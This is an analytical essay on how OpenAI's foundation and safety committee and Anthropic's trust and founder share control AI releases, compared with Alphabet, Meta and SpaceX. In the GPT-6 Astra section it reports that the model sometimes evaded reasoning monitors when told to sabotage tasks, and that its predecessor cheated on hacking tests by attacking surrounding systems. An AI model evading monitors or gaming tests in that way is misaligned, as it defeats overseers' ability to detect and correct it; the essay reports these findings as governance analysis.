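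The foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, but its wealth does. In October 2025 its 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and in November it was closing a funding round at $1.25 trillion. Selling new shares normally reduces the percentage held by existing shareholders, and at $1.25 trillion each percentage point is worth $12.5 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still gave the foundation's stake as 26% in November. OpenAI's prospectus should show whether that figure is out of date once it is published.

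The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, and ignoring new shares, the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The directors would not receive the money, but they would have more to give away, and a charity's directors can easily persuade themselves that making the charity richer makes it better.

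### Safety decisions

Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC's directors must decide safety and security questions based only on the mission, without considering shareholders' returns. This is much stricter than the balancing that the Delaware statute requires. If a six-month delay would cost $10 billion but make a model safer, OpenAI's board could not count the $10 billion against the delay, as an ordinary PBC's board could.

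The rule covers only safety and security. When OpenAI put advertising into ChatGPT in February 2026, its directors could presumably weigh the revenue as directors of any other company could. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. The rule also applies to every action and decision of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can bring a doubtful subject under the rule by acting on it.

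When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, it was a group of directors, including Sam Altman, who could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman has since left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The memorandum now gives it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

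The details of this authority are not public. The memorandum refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. A contract between the foundation and the PBC puts the approval right into effect, but OpenAI is required to send the contract only to the attorney general. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can stop a release but not, for example, whether it must vote on each one or how much time it gets.

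The PBC must also publish OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The attorneys general could still treat the charter as a guide to what the mission requires.

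### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Four parties can affect a model's release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can intervene, and the attorneys general can go to court if the foundation's directors neglect their duties.

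GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful test of this system because there was a reasonable case for delaying the release. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes evaded the monitors.

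The case for release rested on better safeguards and behaviour. In tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself and published the results in *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before the release.

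The public saw little of how OpenAI weighed all this. The two posts do not mention the advisory group, so they don't show what it recommended or whether anyone dissented. OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient under its framework, but did not name the person who made the decision. It also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen protections.

Neither post mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee presumably accepted the release, since it has an approval right. It may have spent weeks questioning engineers and won some of the delays, or it may have approved the plan in an afternoon, and the posts don't show which.

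The attorneys general had no right to advance notice of the release. California must get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither requirement covers the release of a new model, however dangerous. Officials can ask about a new model when they meet the PBC's senior staff, who must be available every quarter and more often as needed, but those conversations are private.

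If the attorneys general thought the committee had allowed a model's release for commercial reasons, they could sue the foundation's directors for breach of duty, or ask the San Francisco Superior Court to rule on a breach of the memorandum. They would have to show what the committee knew and why it acted. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons when it makes a decision. The memorandum does not include this requirement, so a lawsuit would be harder to win.

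OpenAI can also change the earlier steps. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Looser thresholds would make it easier for Altman to approve a model, but they would not reduce the committee's authority, which applies even when the thresholds permit release.

### Who sits on the two boards

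When the restructuring closed, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Taylor chairs both. The same people must protect the mission for the foundation and run a business for the PBC's shareholders. If the foundation used its power to dismiss the PBC's directors, its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. If most of them came to see the PBC as their main responsibility, the foundation's control would do little to protect the mission.

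To limit the problem, the memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, partly from the PBC's own chief compliance officer. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, had to serve only on the foundation's board.

OpenAI met that last requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a researcher who led its work on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021. He joined the committee and can attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter can also attend and receives everything the PBC's directors receive. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government centre that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model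 evaluations. His recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help on the subject he knows best.

Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that wants a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His presence makes it more likely that someone will object inside the committee, but it does not help outsiders find out whether the other members listened.

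Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she said so many foundation directors also serve the company that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that companies have to disclose little by law, so it is hard to know how well any of them is governed. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than the Delaware statute requires, but the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain.

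### Whether the foundation has used its powers

Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but an independent review attributed that decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety.

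OpenAI has not announced any case in which the committee halted a release under the new structure. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by UNB, that the committee considers the full range of safety issues, from weapons to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said the model had not met the bar for staying within its authorised scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the foundation.

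The lack of a known veto is weak evidence either way. A committee that managers respect may rarely need one because they will fix problems before it meets, but a committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which is true, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how many it delayed and how often it required safeguards that managers had not proposed. A few cases in which the committee overruled Altman would be much better evidence of control than the memorandum.

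### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "stolen a charity" and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding them by investing in OpenAI. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove both men and reverse the restructuring.

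A federal jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation, because he had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

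The jury answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict did not establish whether OpenAI had treated the charity lawfully. Musk announced an appeal and called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without a promise that the company would stay a nonprofit, that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm, and that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. His motives were mixed, but they do not determine whether his claim was right. The attorneys general have agreed not to object to the restructuring, so a ruling on its legality looks unlikely unless the appeal succeeds.

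The trial made public hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, including Brockman's personal diaries. Little of this would have come out under the agreements with the attorneys general. A future case about a dangerous release might force similar disclosures from the Safety and Security Committee.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, but it still needs a lot of outside money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT.

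A prospectus should fill some of the gaps in the public record. Investors would expect to read about the foundation's current stake, the terms of the warrant and the directors' conflicts of interest. They would have less reason to ask how the safety committee reached its decisions.

The foundation would keep its power to appoint directors after a listing as long as it kept its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares, and most of its members also sit on the PBC's board. California would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would amount to a change of control, but the memorandum does not expressly give the attorney general a veto. To block the move, he would have to persuade a court that the directors had betrayed the mission.

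## Anthropic's trust, and founder control at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic also lets people without a financial stake choose most of its directors. But Anthropic has never been a charity, so it did not have to negotiate the terms of this arrangement with an attorney general. Its own lawyers and advisers wrote them, and the holders of certain shares can change them. The most powerful of those holders are Anthropic's founders, who received a single share with 50.1% of the general vote as part of the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026.

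### Why Anthropic created a trust

Anthropic explained in 2023 why it wanted the trust. Directors answer only to shareholders, even in a public benefit corporation. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but members of the public who never deal with it cannot, even if its products harm them. Anthropic thought AI might affect these outsiders on an unprecedented scale, for good and ill, so it wanted a shareholder whose job was to consider their interests.

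The result was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme cases rather than ordinary commercial decisions. For example, they would make sure that managers tested new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

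Most trusts benefit particular people, such as the children of someone who has died, and those people can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by people who helped design it. The trustees serve the same purpose as Anthropic, rather than particular people. Members of the public therefore cannot sue them as beneficiaries, although the trust exists largely for the public's sake.

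Anthropic phased in the trust's power. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by an outsider who obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware, quotes a milestone of $6 billion in total funds raised. Anthropic's board decided when the company had reached it. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. The board now has seven seats, so the trust needs to fill four for a majority.

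### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Each served a one-year term, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five who is still a trustee. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

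*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees in office in October 2026. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. If the trustees decide by majority, the four could split evenly and leave the board unchanged.

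Anthropic describes the trustees' expertise as covering AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four made their name in AI safety, as Christiano did. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the prospectus by a blogger who writes about AI, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That fairly describes the trustees' careers, but it may matter less than it seems, because the trustees choose directors and do not assess models. They need to recognise a director who would stand up to the founders, and a former central banker may be as good a judge of that as a machine learning researcher.

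*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that at least one director appointed by the trust has shown no concern with existential risk, the danger that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. It also argues that investors influence the trust and the board, that both are opaque, and that the pressure to raise money affects Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety policies do.

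### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. Under the prospectus, they can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees do not run the company day to day or set its strategy in place of the board, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. They also cannot stop the release of a model.

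The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Anthropic also consults them about changes to its safety framework and sends them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before release. These rights give the trustees information but not a veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

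As with OpenAI's committee, the trustees' power could affect decisions without anyone using it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does.

### The five classes of shares

The trust chooses most of the board, but the founders now control almost every other shareholder decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

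| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from one share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
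| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share adjusts at each vote so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes.

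The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which give them votes beyond the 50.1%. Financial Express lists each founder's holding on 30 September 2026, and these total about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund hold shares without votes. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth $59 billion to $66 billion at the offering price. Together these three own about a third of the company, so the founders own about 15% of the shares that do vote. By this rough calculation, they cast about 57% of the general vote.

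After the gifts they have pledged, the founders would own about 2% of the company but still have the 50.1%. Owners usually lose influence when they sell or give away shares, but the founders would lose very little. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. At the offering price, the remaining 2% of a typical holding would be worth between $340 million and $380 million.

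### How the founders decide

The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Its seven members are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can. After the planned gifts, those four might own little more than 1% of the company. Protos also notes that Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

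If the members cannot reach a majority, the share is generally voted the way Class A holders vote, subject to a quorum. There will always be a majority while all seven members vote for or against a proposal, but if one left or abstained, the other six could split evenly. Outside shareholders might then decide the matter.

Founder LLC can lose the share if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, Anthropic then takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The founders would therefore keep control for about a year and a half after too many of them had left. As few as three founders could keep the 50.1% without starting this process, and two of them would be a majority.

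*Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that after the Class F share ends, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms. Most large American companies now elect every director every year. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, because a bidder who wins one annual election replaces only some of the directors. Class A holders would then elect the seats that the trust does not fill, but replacing those directors would take longer than if every director stood for election each year.

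### An exemption from the stock exchange's rules

Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, which usually requires that most of a company's directors be independent and that independent directors oversee director nominations and executive pay. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

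Strangely, a body created to limit the founders' power gives Anthropic the legal right to put a founder on the nominations committee. The practical harm may be small, because the trustees can elect anyone they like to their four seats, whatever the committee recommends. Anthropic also has a lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But if the trustees come to rely on the nominations committee for candidates, a founder will help choose the people who supervise the founders.

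### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix mistakes, though it expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The supermajority required under these "failsafe" provisions rose as the trust gained power, because Anthropic reasoned that by then it would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

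*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this might leave the trust without real power. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors could abolish the trust, its trustees would have power only as long as they did not upset those investors. Fried and Reiter call the supermajority provision a "kill switch".

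The October 2026 prospectus changed who can do this, and accounts of the new rule differ. Some press reports describe a vote of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relayed an early report by the news site The Information, described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

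The reports are more consistent than they seem. If all shareholders vote together, requiring a majority adds nothing to the founders' consent, because the founders already hold a majority. The requirement matters only if some group of shareholders votes separately. Class E is the obvious candidate, since it excludes the co-founders and exists only to vote on limited matters. Libnanews also reports that Founder LLC needs more than a simple majority of its members for some decisions, which is consistent with the reports that all seven founders must agree. The most likely rule is therefore that the founders must reach a high threshold, perhaps unanimity, and the employees must agree in a separate vote.

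It is also possible that Class A holders vote separately, which would let outside investors block the founders from ending the trust. But Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, which is evidence against this. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but Anthropic would have had good reason to advertise a veto over ending the trust, since it would make the shares more attractive.

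If this reading is right, the power to overrule the trustees has moved from investors to insiders. This helps the trust in one way, because Amazon and Google can no longer threaten it with their votes. But the trust mainly exists to check the people who run Anthropic, and some of those people now help decide whether it survives. The employees are the remaining safeguard, but many own shares and would gain from a fast release, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since some joined because they worried about AI.

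If the founders ended the trust's rights while still holding the Class F share, they would probably elect the entire board, because the trust's four seats would presumably fall under the general vote. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions impose the same lenient balancing duty that applies to every Delaware PBC.

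### A dispute over a six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that its managers consider safe enough to release. The trust's four directors want six more months of tests. The founders do not, and the other three directors side with them. The times below are estimates, since no such dispute has become public.

At first the founders have the advantage. The trustees read the reports on the model and object, but managers can ignore their objections. The model will come out on schedule unless the board intervenes.

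The trust's four directors then outvote the other three, and the board approves the delay. This could take a few days. But their majority depends on all four seats being filled, and the board had a vacancy in September 2026. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would be three to three and the motion would fail. The trustees would have to agree on a new director before the delay could pass, which might take weeks if they had no candidate ready.

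The founders might also win over one of the four directors. If enough trustees agreed, they could remove that director and elect a replacement. But if the trustees had to be persuaded at each step, they would lose time, and a release takes only a moment. The company can withdraw a model after releasing it, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

Next, Dario Amodei might refuse to carry out the board's decision. The four directors could dismiss him in a day, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers in 2023 that the same could not happen at Anthropic. He had a point about the law, because Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors did not have to do at the time. But nothing in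 the share structure stops Anthropic's employees from threatening to leave. Anthropic's seven founders, who have worked together for more than five years, could probably cause a larger walkout than Altman did.

The founders' 50.1% does not help them much at this stage. They can use it to elect the other three directors, whose votes they already have. They can also pass a shareholder proposal in favour of releasing the model, but such proposals are usually only advisory.

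The founders' best option is to end or change the trust's rights. Under Delaware law, a company's board must normally propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's four directors would refuse. The trust would normally also have a veto, because a class of shares votes separately on amendments that would damage its rights. The founders can therefore succeed only if the charter already allows certain shareholders to end those rights without the board or the trust, which seems to be the purpose of the failsafe.

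If it does, the founders need the employees' support. A Delaware company must give shareholders between 10 and 60 days' notice of a meeting, and a listed company usually needs several more weeks to prepare documents for the SEC. A vote could therefore take place within about one to three months, before the six-month delay ends. If the founders must be unanimous, any one of them could protect the trust by voting no, but if four of the seven are enough, the trust's survival would depend on the employees.

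So the trust's directors can probably delay a model for weeks, and for the full six months if the employees or a dissenting founder support them. They are likely to lose if the founders and employees are united against them. Even a short delay could be useful, because it would force the founders to hold a public vote on abolishing their own safeguard, and customers, legislators and journalists would want to know why.

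### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other three listed companies have no equivalent of the trust. Their founders rely on shares that carry extra votes, usually ten votes per share. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote, the founder holds 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) of the votes. This is more than half when *x* is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

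Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025. The formula gives 60% of the votes for that stake, and he actually held about 61%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of the votes at Alphabet with roughly a tenth of the shares. Alphabet also has nonvoting shares, which it can use to pay employees or buy companies without reducing the founders' control.

Elon Musk held 82.4% of SpaceX's votes and roughly 94% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. If the other shares carry one vote each, he must have owned at least 39% of the company.

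| Company | Who has control | Share of votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% (2025) | Roughly 10% (2025) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | About 13% (2025) |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% (June 2026) | At least 39% (estimate) |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 50.1%, or about 57% with their own shares (estimate) | About 10% (September 2026) |

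Musk has the most votes, but he also has the largest stake, so he would bear a large part of any loss he caused. Anthropic's founders have the most votes relative to their stake. They control the general vote collectively, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk each decide alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* draws this contrast with Musk. The difference is real because four of the seven founders have to agree, and any of them could make a disagreement public.

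Founders of the older companies also have to keep enough of their shares to keep control. Ten-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when a founder sells them or gives them away. If Zuckerberg's stake fell below about 9%, he would lose his majority unless other holders of ten-vote shares supported him. Anthropic's founders face no such limit as long as each keeps a small minimum stake. Business Standard compares their arrangement to that of Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders have a similar class of stock.

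Zuckerberg and Musk can also choose a majority of their companies' directors, while Anthropic's founders cannot. This is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour in a comparison of the four companies. A Meta director who objected to Zuckerberg releasing a dangerous model would know that he could replace them at the next annual meeting.

### How outside shareholders vote on AI

Shareholders worried about AI can propose resolutions at a company's annual meeting. Most ask the company to publish a report, and the board can ignore them even if they pass. The voting results are still useful evidence of what outside investors want, because the founders' votes can be separated from everyone else's.

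In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of false information made with their generative AI. The proposal won about 17% of the votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% of the votes against it and every other shareholder voted, about 44% of the outside votes at Meta were in favour. The same calculation gives about 37% at Alphabet. Some outside shareholders never vote, so support among those who did was higher, perhaps more than half at Meta.

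An outside majority could not have passed the proposal at either company. At Alphabet, though, probably more than half of the outside votes were against even a report, so the votes do not show that founders blocked caution that investors in general wanted. Large fund managers own shares in the whole economy, so they had good reason to favour the proposal if the theory about diversified shareholders is right. The proposal was about misinformation, and investors might vote differently on whether to delay a model that could help hackers. SpaceX has no comparable record because it has been listed only since June 2026.

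Meta's shareholders also spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Zuckerberg, who owns about 13% of Meta, would bear about $2.3 billion of that, and the other shareholders the remaining $15.7 billion. Outside investors are sometimes right about a risk that a founder dismisses, and they then pay most of the resulting costs.

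A resolution at Anthropic would need the support of the founders, or a deadlock among them, to pass. Class A holders outside the founding group would have only about 43% of the vote even if all of them voted in favour. Anthropic's trustees could take such a result seriously, since they choose directors without needing anyone's votes, but they have no duty to do so.

### The case for insulation

Anthropic tells investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, and that it might delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. An ordinary board could make the same choice, but a founder who controls the vote can make it without worrying that other shareholders will replace the directors.

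The theory of amoral drift supports this argument, because the threat of a takeover cannot push Anthropic's directors into a more profitable and more harmful strategy. Somebody who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the vote and could not remove any director the trust had elected. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. The company considers this an advantage because it has long worried that authoritarian governments or other dangerous groups might get control of powerful AI.

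Founders can also keep control without making investors much worse off. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 41% of American listings had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The difference in returns may partly reflect the ability of founders of the most promising companies to demand extra votes. The data also measures returns to shareholders rather than harm to the public.

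### Answerable to neither shareholders nor the public

The founders' freedom from investors does not make them answerable to anyone else. Outside shareholders cannot remove the Class F share while at least three founders remain eligible, and the trustees cannot remove it either. The trustees can have the founders dismissed from their jobs through the board, but the prospectus treats the founders' votes as separate from their work as managers. According to UA.News, Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the founders and of the trust may differ from theirs. Those interests may also differ from the public's, and the public, unlike investors, did not choose to take that risk.

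The interests of Anthropic's founders are partly financial. Each founder's shares were worth about $17 billion to $19 billion at the offering price. Their pledge to give away 80% of the shares weakens the personal financial motive, since each would keep less than $4 billion. But the founders will presumably choose the causes that receive the rest, and those causes will get more if Anthropic grows faster. OpenAI's foundation has the same problem with its warrant.

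The founders also depend on investors and suppliers, and their 50.1% of the votes does little to protect them from running out of money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they supply much of that computing. Anthropic has to keep its revenue growing to meet these commitments, so the founders may feel as much pressure to release a profitable model as an ordinary board would.

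The founders' control therefore helps the public most if they are more cautious than their investors, and is most dangerous if they are less cautious. The trust would protect the public in the second case, so it matters a lot whether the founders and employees can abolish it. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing the full agreement that governs the trust, as *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* asked. It could also require a one-year wait before a founders' vote to overrule the trust takes effect. In the example above, the six-month delay would then end before the founders could cancel it.

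## What happened when money and mission pulled apart

Anthropic's trustees and founders have not fought in public over a release, so nobody knows whether the trust would survive such a fight. But frontier developers have faced other choices between money and their stated missions. OpenAI's board lost a struggle over its chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gave up money or time for what they described as reasons of safety or principle. To compare these cases, it helps to ask how much money was at stake in each, who had formal power, who actually decided, what happened, and what people still dispute.

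### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's for-profit arm was worth about $86 billion in November 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Humanity-First Corporate Structures Highlight AI’s Growing Mind-Body Problem*. Microsoft and many employees held stakes in it, but the nonprofit's board had formal control.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts, although neither group had formal power over the board. Most of the directors who had removed him left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the departing directors as focused on AI safety and their replacements as mostly from the top of government and the technology industry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the new board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed,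 and effective governance".

People still dispute why the board acted. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode after the old directors had lost the power struggle, and attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not a disagreement over safety. OpenAI published a summary of the review rather than the full report. One former director instead emphasized that the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts could be true. Directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them cannot supervise his safety decisions, so a breakdown in trust matters for the mission even if no particular model was in dispute.

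Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on the governance of AI startups, argue that concern about safety led OpenAI to combine a nonprofit with a for-profit company. They say this combination led to friction on the board, the attempt to remove Altman and later departures from the team that studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Their account plausibly explains why the board and the managers wanted different things, but it doesn't contradict WilmerHale's finding about what triggered the dismissal.

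It is also hard to say whether Microsoft or the staff mattered more to Altman's return. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes OpenAI as a Microsoft "satellite" since 2019, when Microsoft's first $1 billion gave it privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to influence its work. The staff's threat to leave brought Altman back, but Microsoft's offer of jobs made that threat believable. Without the offer, the staff could have found work elsewhere, though probably not all together and not within a week.

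Gill Whitehead notes that many of the people who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company joined after Altman's return (Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*). The directors who can now dismiss him therefore know that most of those who last tried lost their seats.

A governance problem caused the dismissal, and commercial pressure reversed it. The case is good evidence that formal control can fail when the staff and the main supplier both oppose it. It is weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it blocked a dangerous model, because the old board gave staff and the public only a vague reason, and directors who could point to a specific danger might have had more support.

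### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version committed Anthropic to pausing model development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

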